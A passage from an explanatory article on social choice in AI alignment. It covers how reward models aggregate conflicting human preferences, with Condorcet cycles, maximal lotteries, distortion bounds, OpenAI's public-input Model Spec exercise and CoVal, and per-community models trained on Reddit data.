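Sixty people always prefer more jokes, 40 always prefer fewer, and all 100 prefer the clearer reply when the number of jokes is equal. Every comparison in the table therefore splits 60–40, which produces evenly spaced rewards. Based on reply B's reward, a joke is worth 0.27 points, so C's three jokes should be worth 0.81. C's reward is only 0.54, so the model has to subtract 0.27 points for clarity.

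In another case, annotators compare two replies that contain no jokes, and all 100 choose the clearer one. The model gives that reply the lower reward because one case has too little influence on the fit to outweigh 1,000 others. Averaging people's own weights, as the Moral Machine system does, could not cause this reversal, since everyone gives clarity a positive weight.

The theorem covers a broad family of loss functions, including Bradley–Terry. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended it from simple weighted sums like this one to richer reward models. The theorem shows that reversals are possible, but not how often they occur. A large reward model has far more than two features and can adjust them during training, so it has more ways to fit a case on which everyone agrees.

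Researchers have also found repairs. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* studies a setting in which principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity take the place of human voters. Unanimity fails when the model prefers a reply that every principle ranks lower, and reweighting the loss can prevent this. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead writes the required rankings as constraints and solves for rewards that satisfy them, with a separate adjustment for each candidate reply. These adjustments help with replies that people have ranked, but a new reply has no adjustment.

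Shared parameters also have an advantage, because they make a model more likely to treat similar cases alike. A model with one parameter for cruelty and another for targeting believers can exactly fit the majority verdicts on all three jokes in the section on precedents. It would then follow the alternative rule described there, and annotators who only compared replies would never know.

### What one comparison per person leaves out

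Suppose people split 50–50 between two replies. They might all be nearly indifferent, or half might strongly prefer one reply and half the other. If each person makes one comparison, the data are the same in both cases.

Halpern and colleagues give an example of two replies with the same average value of 2. One is worth 2 to everybody, while the other is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. A developer can't tell from one comparison per person which reply is which. That might not matter to a developer who cares only about the average, but one who wants to avoid benefiting one group at another's expense would choose the reply that is worth 2 to everyone.

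Two comparisons from each person can help if the developer records which answers came from the same person. Indifferent people will give matching answers on two closely related pairs about half the time, while people with strong views will nearly always match. The proofs that Halpern and colleagues survey assume that people judge replies by the same measurable features and differ only in how much weight they give each one. Under that assumption and some technical conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out how many people hold each set of weights. In a related model, asking people to pick the best of three replies also works. How long a person takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

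Without such assumptions, no fixed number of options per question is enough. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that, for any number *k*, two populations can choose favourites in the same proportions from every set of up to *k* options and still differ on some set of *k* + 1. Pairs are enough if preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options can be arranged in a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Some requests may fit this pattern, such as when people differ only in how long they want a reply to be.

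### Majority cycles and lotteries

Suppose the 30 people in group 2 decide that the note on the caveated limerick is preachy, and now rank the full answer first, refusal second and the caveated answer last. Refusal then beats the caveated answer 70–30, the caveated answer beats the full one 70–30, and the full answer beats refusal 60–40. This is a *Condorcet cycle*. Each person's ranking is consistent, but whichever reply the chatbot gives, a majority would prefer a different one.

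No set of rewards can reproduce these majorities, because refusal would need a higher reward than the caveated answer, the caveated answer a higher reward than the full answer, and the full answer a higher reward than refusal. A reward model breaks the cycle by Borda count. Refusal wins with 110 points, against 100 for the caveated answer and 90 for the full answer, even though 60 people prefer the full answer to refusal.

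A *maximal lottery* avoids picking one winner. Let $M(y, z) = P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y)$ be the margin by which *y* beats *z*. A maximal lottery gives each reply a probability $p(y)$ such that, for every reply *z*,

$$\sum_y p(y)\, M(y, z) \geq 0$$

On average, no single reply and no other lottery beats this one by majority. In a cycle of three, each reply's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins here are 40, 40 and 20 points, so the chatbot refuses 40% of the time, gives the full answer 40% of the time and gives the caveated answer 20% of the time.

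*Nash learning from human feedback* applies this idea to training. Instead of a reward model, the developer trains a model that takes two replies and predicts which one people would prefer. The chatbot then plays a game against other versions of itself, and its score is the probability that people prefer its reply to its opponent's. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The equilibrium is a maximal lottery if there is a single request with a fixed list of replies and no limit on how far the chatbot may move from its starting point.

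Although a maximal lottery can choose randomly, it doesn't give minorities a proportional share. If one option beats every other option head to head (a *Condorcet winner*), the lottery always picks it. For the original limerick rankings, the chatbot would always give the caveated answer. In the two-camp case, it would always give the full answer, and the 40 would never get their favourite. If the only options are "allow" and "refuse", a 51–49 split has the same effect as a unanimous vote.

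The lottery can also change abruptly. Starting from the original rankings, suppose members of group 2 turn against the note one by one. After nine have switched, the caveated answer still beats refusal 51–49 and the chatbot always gives it. After eleven, refusal wins 51–49, and the lottery gives the caveated answer only 32% of the time. When there is a cycle, identical requests can get different replies, so the policy fails the weak form of consistency. With the 40/40/20 lottery, 64% of pairs of identical requests get different replies.

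Adding exact copies of a reply does not affect a maximal lottery, which is an advantage over Borda counting. According to Halpern and colleagues, adding near-copies still can, however similar they are to the original.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a family of rules that aim to serve groups in proportion to their size. A setting controls how strongly each rule favours options with majority support. At any finite value, the rule sometimes departs from the majority's ranking, and it always agrees with that ranking only in the limit. A developer therefore has to give up some agreement with majorities to get proportionality. (Sets of calibrated reward functions, described earlier, are another way to keep minority rankings.)

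It is unclear how often cycles arise among real replies. A cycle matters less if it involves only unpopular replies. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains that there must be a cycle if no reply is a Condorcet winner, but that a Condorcet winner can exist even when other replies form a cycle.

The reward model's design also affects how many cycles it encounters. It first converts each reply into an embedding, and two replies with the same embedding must get the same reward. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's error into two parts. One comes from treating different replies as the same, and it shrinks as embeddings become more detailed. The other comes from conflicts between majorities that no set of rewards can fit, and it tends to grow, because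 a detailed embedding exposes conflicts that a crude one hides. In the paper's tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers, the two parts moved in opposite directions as expected, and the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, so a bigger and better reward model won't remove the disagreement.

### How much satisfaction a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure what is lost when a developer sees comparisons but not how much people value each reply. Suppose each person's value for a reply lies between 0 and 1. The *distortion* of a method is

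$$\frac{\text{average value of the best possible policy}}{\text{average value of the policy the method produces}}$$

in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that some population could get only a third of the value available to it.

The result depends on η, which sets how closely people's choices follow their values. Each person prefers *y* to *z* with probability $\sigma(\eta(u_y - u_z))$, where $u_y$ and $u_z$ are their values for the two replies. With η = 5, a person picks the reply they value more 99.3% of the time if the values differ by 1, and 62% of the time if they differ by 0.1. A value gap ten times as large therefore moves the probability only about four times as far from 50%.

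This flattening hides strong preferences. Suppose 20 of 100 people value reply A at 1 and every other reply at 0, while the other 80 value A at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. With η = 5, every comparison comes out almost exactly 50–50. The data don't distinguish A from the other replies, even though A's average value is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08. If there are many replies, any rule based on these comparisons will probably pick one of the others, reducing average value by a factor of 2.5. The people who miss out are a minority with a lot at stake, like the students in the Pell Grant example.

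Gölz and colleagues turn this construction into a general limit. If each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

which is about 2.53 for η = 5 and close to η/2 when η is large. Nash learning achieves exactly this limit, so it is the best possible by this measure. The reward-model route has a distortion of at least about η for large η, roughly twice as bad, and at most the square of the expression above. More comparisons per person don't lower the limit for rules such as Borda and maximal lotteries, which avoid options that lose to every other option.

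These bounds for reward models assume that training can change the chatbot without limit. Developers usually keep it close to its starting point, and the distortion from using a reward model can then be much worse, growing exponentially in η. This happens when annotators mostly compare replies with one that the chatbot hardly ever writes. The rewards then reflect how well each reply does against that rare one, and may misrank the replies the chatbot does write. Nash learning keeps its guarantee in this setting.

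*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Haghtalab with Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, is more favourable to reward models. It caps extreme rewards and examines how far the training examples differ from what the chatbot writes. When the two match, the usual method can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one, and the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Distortion still can't be close to 1 for every population, because the general limit applies with one comparison per person. But the paper's results suggest that a developer can avoid the worst outcomes by collecting comparisons of the chatbot's own replies.

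### What experiments add

These theorems all describe idealised training. The Borda result assumes complete data and unrestricted rewards, while the distortion bounds cover one request at a time and assume a particular model of how people choose. The theorems show the direction of a method's bias, but not how large that bias will be in a real chatbot.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (October 2026), Brodkey, Tamez and Roth measured distortion with human data. They took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, and learned a single lottery over the coffees for everyone. They then used ratings held back from training to compare this lottery with the best one for each of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise.

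For the group that fared worst, average distortion was 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 when a coffee was picked at random. Nash learning raised satisfaction in the population as a whole but lowered it in several groups. In the main test, the simulated choices followed people's ratings exactly. The theory gives no upper limit on distortion in that case, so 1.28 is mild by comparison.

A second test gave a different result. Claude Haiku 4.5, playing 16 personas, rated six answers to why the sky is blue. Worst-group distortion was 1.36 under Nash learning and 1.74 under random choice, partly because two of the six answers were wrong. Across the two tests, learning from the whole population helped when some answers were bad for nearly everyone, and hurt some groups when tastes differed. The limerick case is more like the coffee test, because tastes differ in both. Brodkey and colleagues got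 the lowest distortion in both tests by giving different groups different lotteries.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models built on language models, using data from Anthropic, which had asked annotators to choose the more helpful reply in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. An ordinary reward model mixes the two standards without recording which one applied. The team instead trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each reply. The range was wider where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, although nobody had labelled those cases.

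They then penalised replies with a wide range. This sharply reduced how often the model preferred replies to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. The technique could also flag requests like the limerick for closer attention. But penalising disputed replies favours caution, so it would help the 40 who want a refusal only if refusing is less disputed than answering.

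None of these tests trained a chatbot on the same verdicts by both routes and compared the results. The closest evidence is the experiment by Ali and colleagues, described earlier, in which models trained on majority labels remained more toxic than models trained on every rating. It confirms that taking a majority vote before training changes how a model behaves, although it used ratings instead of comparisons.

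### Whether voting axioms should guide training

Voting theorists judge rules by axioms, which are conditions a good rule should meet. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule can meet all four of these: produce a collective ranking from every possible set of individual rankings, rank one option above another whenever everyone does, rank each pair using only people's views of that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator. Borda counting violates the third axiom, so adding or removing refusal could change which of the other two replies wins.

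*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem and a theorem by Amartya Sen to training on human feedback. Sen showed that a rule that respects unanimity can't also guarantee even two people the final say over some matter of their own. A developer who wanted to let each religious community decide how a chatbot talks about it would run into this problem.

The case for using axioms is that they reveal a hidden choice. A developer who reads the Bradley–Terry loss as a statistical formula may not notice that it favours compromise over majority support. Axioms also expose plain faults. Halpern and colleagues argue that unanimity is worth studying even though perfect agreement is rare, because a method that violates it ignores the strongest possible signal of consensus.

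One objection is that elections differ from training. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) examines these differences and how they affect the meaning of the classic theorems. Voters choose from a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can write endless replies that nobody has ranked. The reward model is also only an intermediate step, so a chatbot that nearly always refused before training may keep refusing often even if the reward model ranks refusal last.

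Another objection is that the usual method works well despite breaking the rules. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) starts from this puzzle and proves that if a single annotator labels each pair of replies, the method follows the majority on each pair and picks a Condorcet winner when there is one. But the "majority" for each pair in the training data is then one person's choice, and on a pair that splits people 60–40, that person is in the minority 40% of the time.

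The objections are stronger against some axioms than others. Respecting unanimity and ignoring duplicate replies disadvantage no group, so a developer has little reason not to test for both. But requiring a Condorcet winner to win favors the majority. In the two-camp case, it would replace the caveated answer with the full one, which 40 of the 100 people like least. A developer who thinks those 40 people's preferences should influence the result has a reason to break that axiom on purpose.

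## OpenAI's public input: from rankings of replies to written rules

A reward model turns people's verdicts into numbers that are hard to read or dispute. OpenAI has also tried turning verdicts into written rules. In work published in August 2025, it compared the rankings from its survey of about 1,000 people with its *Model Spec* and used the differences to propose new wording.

### Ranking the same replies twice

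About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and the rest lived in 18 other countries. Each reviewed 5 to 20 invented requests for which OpenAI thought the ideal reply might be a matter of opinion. Every request came with four replies. A model wrote three of them to reflect different views about the best answer, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the replies and explained their choices.

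OpenAI then gave the Spec to GPT-5 Thinking, a model that reasons through a problem before answering, and had it rank the same replies according to the Spec. OpenAI calls this the *Model Spec Ranker*. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

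An average of 80% could hide a group that disagrees with the Spec much more often. Suppose the ranker orders the limerick replies as group 3 does: caveated, full, refuse. Of the three possible pairs of replies, group 3 agrees with the ranker on all three, group 2 on two and group 1 on one. Average agreement across the 100 people is 63%, but it is only 33% for the 40 people in group 1, who want a refusal.

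The figure also depends on the ranker. OpenAI warns that earlier training on human preference data probably influenced how the ranker interprets the Spec. Its rankings may therefore match those of participants partly because of that training. To test this, the same model could rank the replies without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would be weak evidence about whether people support the rules.

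### Turning gaps into rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the largest gaps into changes to the Spec. One was fully automated:

1. A reasoning model examines requests on which participants and the ranker disagree, along with participants' explanations.
2. It proposes a change to the Spec.
3. The ranker ranks the replies again using the changed Spec.
4. The system keeps the changes that bring the ranker closer to the participants.

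In one version, the model read large batches of conversations, which helps it spot broad patterns. In another, it read one conversation at a time and could reason longer about details. Both versions produced many of the same proposals.

In the other method, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' explanations supported each change, contradicted it or didn't address it. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, an inference the automated method missed. But a researcher can't carefully read the responses of a much larger crowd.

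Like the search for the most coherent verdicts in the section on precedents, the automated method looks for the rule that overrules the fewest people. It could go wrong on the three jokes discussed there. Suppose the Spec contains the rule that all 100 people accept, under which the chatbot must refuse all three jokes. This rule matches 180 of their 300 verdicts, while the alternative rule, which allows mild jokes about clothes, matches 200. The automated method would replace the rule everyone accepts with the alternative, which nobody held, to raise agreement from 60% to 67%.

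A researcher who read the explanations might notice this, and so might the 100 people if someone asked them about the new rule. OpenAI acknowledges that it didn't check its final proposals with participants, and that it would have to ask them about each change and its effects on the model to find out what they really thought.

The exercise focused on preferences shared across the crowd, so minority views had little chance of becoming rules. Users can override many of the Spec's rules, which helps people with minority views about their own conversations. Overriding rules doesn't help the 40, because they object to the chatbot writing such limericks for anyone.

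### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI sorted the proposals into *clarifications* of unclear wording, which were consistent with the Spec's principles, and *changes of principle*, which conflicted with them. It then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, practical limits and changes already under way. Public input is less likely to change the rules that take priority over developers' and users' instructions.

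One adopted change concerned political content. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, gives both versions. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content", which might have left a reader unsure whether a speech praising one candidate counted as "general". The new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", even if it is about a particular politician, party or campaign. Both versions forbid content that manipulates a person or demographic group by exploiting their characteristics.

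LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) describes the same change and two popular proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular people or groups, but OpenAI thought the risk of large-scale individual targeting was too great. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI was already open to this but postponed it to do more research and product work first.

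OpenAI soon ended the postponement, saying in October 2025 that it would allow erotica. Its chief executive defended the decision against critics, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (2025). By March 2026 the company was retreating from the plan. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) describes technical problems in testing, including trouble removing references to bestiality and incest. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's age-prediction system, which was supposed to keep minors out, was wrong about 10% of the time in internal tests.

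Rankings of four replies can't reveal problems like these. As OpenAI points out, participants judged erotica without having to consider children's safety. Their support therefore doesn't show that they would accept a system that misjudged one user in ten.

### Criteria that people can score

A ranking doesn't show why someone prefers a reply, so participants also rated six criteria for each prompt, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues released these ratings in January 2026 as the *CoVal* dataset. It covers 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, after language models helped remove irrelevant, unclear or self-contradictory entries. Dong and colleagues used CoVal data to test their rules for collective consent.

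The list of criteria for a prompt is called a *rubric*. There are two versions of each:

- *CoVal-full* keeps all the usable criteria, including ones that conflict.
- *CoVal-core* keeps up to four criteria with high average ratings that are compatible with one another.

In CoVal-full, a criterion with average rating $\bar{r}$ from *n* people contributes

$$\bar{r} \times n^{1/4}$$

to the score of any reply that satisfies it. OpenAI adds up these contributions and divides by the highest total that any reply could get. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria with more raters, but a criterion needs 16 times as many raters to double its contribution.

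Suppose ten people rate a criterion +8 and six rate it −8. The average is (80 − 48)/16 = +2, and the fourth root of 16 is 2, so the criterion contributes 4. If all sixteen had rated it +2, the contribution would be the same. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a sharp split from mild support, although CoVal-full keeps the information needed to tell them apart.

A single participant can have a large effect. Only the participant who adds a criterion rates it, so if they give it +10, it contributes 10, as much as a criterion that 16 people rate +5 on average. The average prompt has about 15 criteria, and only six of them came with the survey, so most criteria probably have a single rater.

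For the limerick, suppose the 100 people rate two criteria.

| Criterion | Group 1 (40) | Group 2 (30) | Group 3 (30) | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | +8 | −8 | −8 | −1.6 | −5.1 |
| Notes that the joke is about clothes, not people | +6 | −3 | +8 | +3.9 | +12.3 |

Before the final division, the caveated answer scores 12.3, the full answer 0 and refusal −5.1. Unlike a majority vote, this method counts how strongly people feel. If the 40 rated refusal +10 and the other 60 rated it −5, its average would be +1, and it would score 3.2, ahead of the full answer. But this gives people a reason to exaggerate. If everyone used the ends of the scale, refusal would average −2 and the larger side would prevail again.

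### What the core version leaves out

CoVal-core begins by rewriting every criterion so that its weight is positive. "Refuses the request", at −1.6, would become something like "writes the limerick", at +1.6. If these were the only two criteria, both would stay, because a reply can satisfy both. A reply's core score is the fraction of criteria it satisfies, so the caveated answer scores 100%, the full answer 50% and refusal 0%. The rubric no longer reflects the 40 people's objection, and a criterion that split people 60–40 counts as much as one that everybody supports.

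Hitzig and colleagues say that CoVal-core often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives among their participants. This can happen because selecting compatible criteria tends to remove the points on which people disagree. In one of their published examples, a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants gave positive average ratings both to avoiding unrequested religious commentary and to including Islamic context. CoVal-core contains neither criterion but keeps one that calls for simple analogies.

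A reply that tried to satisfy every criterion in the full version would often be far too long, and some of the criteria contradict each other. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that using the score as a training target could encourage wordy replies that meet the criteria only superficially. They regard CoVal mainly as a tool for diagnosis and research.

### How well the scores predict people's choices

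To test the scores, Hitzig's team recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original study. The test used 140 of the prompts. For each one, a language model rewrote the crowd's favourite reply twice, once to add features from the CoVal-full rubric and once only to improve general clarity and helpfulness. Participants then ranked both rewrites and the original.

When two replies had different CoVal scores, participants preferred the higher-scored one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This held for both versions of CoVal and for both new and returning participants. The team also combined people's rankings of the three replies by averaging each reply's position, which is in effect a Borda count. CoVal-full matched the combined ranking on 75% of pairs and CoVal-core on 76%.

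The scores therefore predict the crowd's ordering better than they predict individual choices. We would expect this when people disagree, because no single ordering can match everyone's choices.

The two versions matched the crowd's ordering less often on the replies from the original study, agreeing on 61% and 58% of pairs. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the two studies directly, because the replies were so different. But the lower figures may be a better guide to contested cases, because the original replies reflected different opinions about how to answer, while the new ones were all versions of a reply the crowd already liked. The original study should also have been the easier test, because the same people had ranked those replies just before rating the criteria.

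### Who interprets a written rule

Each CoVal rubric applies to a single prompt. Requests for a limerick about nuns' habits and for one about monks' robes would each get a rubric from a different group of about 17 people, and the two groups might set different standards. A rule in the Spec could cover both requests and others that nobody has judged. OpenAI argues that specific guidance reduces variation across similar prompts, especially because a model rarely knows a user's full situation.

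Precedents can also be extended to new cases, but someone has to decide which cases are similar. Written rules leave room for discretion too, because their words have to be interpreted. OpenAI's example is a rule that the model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". Models could interpret this differently and rank the same replies in different orders, since "generally" allows exceptions without specifying them.

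Suppose OpenAI adds the rule the 100 people agreed on to the Spec. One model might treat mocking religious dress as targeting believers and a teasing tone as demeaning, and so refuse all three jokes. Its successor might treat clothes as a separate target, and so write both the limerick and the cruel joke about the clothes. Each model would apply the rule consistently, but replacing the first with the second would change the policy without a vote or any change to the text.

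Specific criteria leave room for discretion too. In one CoVal prompt, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One core criterion is that the reply should affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Hitzig and colleagues give a reply by GPT-5-Chat full marks on this criterion. The reply encourages kindness and respect, but its sample script leaves a blank where the family's own belief should go, so a stricter grader could easily have failed it.

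OpenAI's staff can explain what a rule means when they review a proposal. They can't do this for the hundreds of thousands of rankings needed to produce the proposals, so those rankings depend on how the ranker interprets the rules. In March 2026, OpenAI released *Model Spec Evals*, a set of test scenarios that it uses partly to check whether models interpret the Spec as intended.

Worked examples in the Spec can also limit a model's discretion, but only if they cover hard cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the examples added in October 2026 are overdetermined, meaning that several considerations support the same answer. A model can get these examples right without learning what to do when considerations conflict.

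### What the October 2026 rewrite changed

The October 2026 version is organised around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The strictest prohibitions and the main rules about whose instructions take priority are the same. OpenAI dropped or cut back sections on loving humanity and being curious, which it classed as style guidance.

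The new Spec tells the model to approach questions objectively but lets it take a side when a user asks, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Constantin doesn't mention the 2025 wording on political content for broad audiences, which came from the public exercise, so it is unclear whether the rewrite kept it. OpenAI also concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so the chatbot may not follow even the rules that were kept.

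The 80% agreement figure is out of date because it describes an older version of the Spec. But OpenAI published the participants' responses, so anyone could have a ranker apply the new Spec to the same replies and see whether the gaps have changed. They would need to use the same ranker for both versions to tell a change in the rules from a change in interpretation. An advantage of written rules is that a developer can test new wording against old verdicts in this way before training a model on it.

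### Who counts as the public

The roughly 1,000 participants are a small sample of the world's population, and OpenAI acknowledges that requiring them to read English introduced bias. Participants could explain their rankings in their own language, but people who couldn't read the English replies couldn't take part. If few followers of the religion in the limerick read English, the exercise might miss most of the 40. OpenAI also chose the requests, which shaped the views it could discover.

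A larger sample would not settle which people to consult. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) discusses several possibilities, including a system's users, paid study participants, poll respondents and anyone who wants to report a problem. These groups may well give different answers. In polls Dai describes, AI experts and users of the chatbot Claude are generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans is generally negative. Users' conversations show how people behave in real situations but not their reasons, which researchers can ask about in a structured study.

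According to Dai, academic studies typically pay participants up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states but worth much more in some other countries. The researchers at a workshop that Dai ran in August 2026 were unsure how this pay affects who chooses to participate.

A company can consult a well-chosen sample of people and still ignore the results. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the limits on how developers and users can direct the model. Staff from across the company approve the final changes, and participants can't overrule them.

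In its defence, OpenAI argues that participants' rankings don't show every risk. People who judge one reply at a time aren't considering whether a permissive rule would allow manipulation on a huge scale, or whether the model can reliably tell what a user intends. The company also argues that publishing the rules lets outsiders criticise them and see what has changed. With the October 2026 version, it invited the public to say where they disagree with the balance it struck.

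The point about hidden risks is convincing for tailored political messages, because each message might look harmless to the person ranking it and the damage might come only when a campaign sends millions. But a company could make the same argument against almost any result it disliked. A fairer response would be to explain the risk to the participants, show them the proposed rule and ask again. OpenAI says better methods would give people more context and more time to deliberate, but in 2025 its reviewers weighed these risks on the participants' behalf.

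## A separate model for each community

OpenAI used its survey to propose one set of rules for all its users. A developer can instead leave disagreements between groups unsettled and give each group a model that follows its own verdicts. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting a single reward model treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared answer. Training separate models removes this assumption between groups but usually keeps it within each group.

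A website can train one classifier for each of its forums. A developer can sort annotators into clusters and fit a reward model to each, or attach small community models to a large shared one. Jiang, Ustun and Hullman, in *Learning from Personal Preferences*, propose an ensemble in which each model specialises in one segment of the population. The cheapest version is a single model that takes a community's name or a stated perspective as part of its input. (The calibrated sets of reward models described earlier also contain several viewpoints, but without group labels.)

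### The limerick with three models

If each of the three groups has its own model, group 1 gets a refusal, group 2 gets the full limerick and group 3 gets the limerick with a caveat. All 100 people get their first choice, compared with at most 40 if everyone gets the same reply.

Separate models also avoid the contradiction that majority voting produced on the three jokes, because each group interprets the agreed rule's two conditions consistently.

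The drawback is that users from different communities get different replies to the same request, as they do when the developer assigns each user a chatbot at random. Here the reply depends on the user's community, so the policy is consistent only if community is a relevant difference between users. It plausibly is relevant to how blunt the chatbot should be with the user, but less plausibly to whether it should tell a joke about other people.

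Smaller groups also give less reliable estimates. The standard error of a share *p* estimated from *n* people is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

On an evenly split question, the standard error is 5 percentage points for a sample of 100 people and about 9 for a sample of 30. A small sample from a community, like a small panel, is therefore more likely to show the wrong majority.

### A classifier for each forum

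Reddit is divided into thousands of forums called subreddits, where volunteer moderators enforce local rules. A general toxicity classifier can't capture all of these rules. For example, one moderator used word counts to decide which comments to remove, because the forum required sophisticated, well-sourced answers (*Needling Through the Threads*, 2025).

Early work trained a separate classifier for each forum. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) describes 100 of them, each trained on comments that one subreddit's moderators had removed and an equal number they had left up. Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *SLM-Mod*, did the same with small language models for 15 subreddits. The best type of small model matched the moderators' decisions 78% of the time on average, compared with 66% for GPT-4o, a much larger model that was given each subreddit's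 written rules. But the small models had been trained on thousands of past decisions and GPT-4o had not, so the gap doesn't show that training a separate model for each subreddit helped.

Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *VASTU*. They collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits and trained models to tell each community's most upvoted comments from its less popular ones. Their best separate models averaged a ROC AUC of 0.74 (guessing scores 0.5), and one model trained on all the communities together scored 0.73. The gap was wider for the simplest type of model, where separate models averaged 0.69 and the shared model scored 0.65.

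Each separate model had only about a fifteenth of the pooled model's data, so matching it is a better result than the one-point gap suggests. Still, a website with a good pooled classifier would gain little by training a separate one for each community.

Describing the community to a general-purpose model worked worse, with a best score of 0.62 from GPT-4o, though newer models may do better. Written rules may be a poor guide to what a community enforces. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) used past removals to infer which expressions each subreddit penalises, and found that communities enforce seemingly shared norms quite differently. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and Wyss (2026) argue that a prompt containing the rules can't fully govern a model's behaviour in any case.

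### Community models attached to a larger one

A chatbot has to write replies as well as judge them, and training a large one for every community would be expensive. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, kept one large model and added six small ones, trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each small model comments on the user's request, and the large model uses the comments in one of three ways:

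- To present a range of views, it summarises all six comments.
- To reflect a stated perspective, it picks the comment that fits best and bases its reply on that.
- To match a population, it works out its answer probabilities separately for each comment, then averages them using each community's share of the population.

For the limerick, each group gets its own reply under the second option. The third option returns to the label distribution, so the chance of refusal is about 40% if the weights are right.

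Feng's team tested the second option by asking models whether a given value supports or opposes an action. ChatGPT was right 60% of the time on its own, 66% with an instruction to consider diverse values, and 73% with the community models. In another test, it had to predict the most common answer of a group, such as Republicans or college graduates, to American survey questions. Its accuracy there rose only from 53% to 56%.

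Adding another small model can help the system represent a community that the original developer overlooked. When the team added a model trained on Asian or African cultural norms, the system's answers moved closer to survey responses from countries on that continent, with little effect on answers for other countries. The improvement was small, at 5–7%.

The large model still controls the final text. When it summarised all the comments, its reply reflected only about half of them, and about a third of the reply's sentences contained nothing from any of them. Giving a minority its own model therefore does not guarantee that its view reaches the user.

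### Telling one model whom to answer for

Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024), in *ComPO*, trained one model for all the communities by adding the subreddit's name to the start of each question. They assumed a community preferred the later of two comments if it got at least twice as many upvotes as the earlier one. This gave them about 1.4 million comparisons from 187 subreddits.

They then asked people to guess which of two answers a subreddit would upvote more. People chose the community-aware model's answer 46.5% of the time and the ordinary model's 37.1% of the time; the rest were ties. The difference was largest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, while results for history forums were mixed. The judges resembled each forum's members, but only 58% used that forum even occasionally.

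The community's name helped much less when the task was to predict real votes, raising a reward model's accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points in any subject area. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question itself often reveals the community, which makes the name redundant. This may also explain why the pooled classifier in *VASTU* did so well.

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 general-purpose models on 6,919 Reddit communities. Each model read a profile of the community and chose which of about four replies its members preferred. The best model was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for communities with fewer subscribers, which are the most likely to lose under a common policy and so have the most to gain from separate treatment.

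A developer also cannot expect a model to pick up local norms by taking part in a community. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed language-model agents in simulated debates with invented norms. The agents failed to learn the norms even when doing so would have made them more accurate, and they copied other participants' irrelevant habits.

### One policy for the worst-off group

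A developer can learn what each group wants and still give everyone the same model. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do this by training for whichever group is worst off:

1. Start with one reward model for each expected group.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
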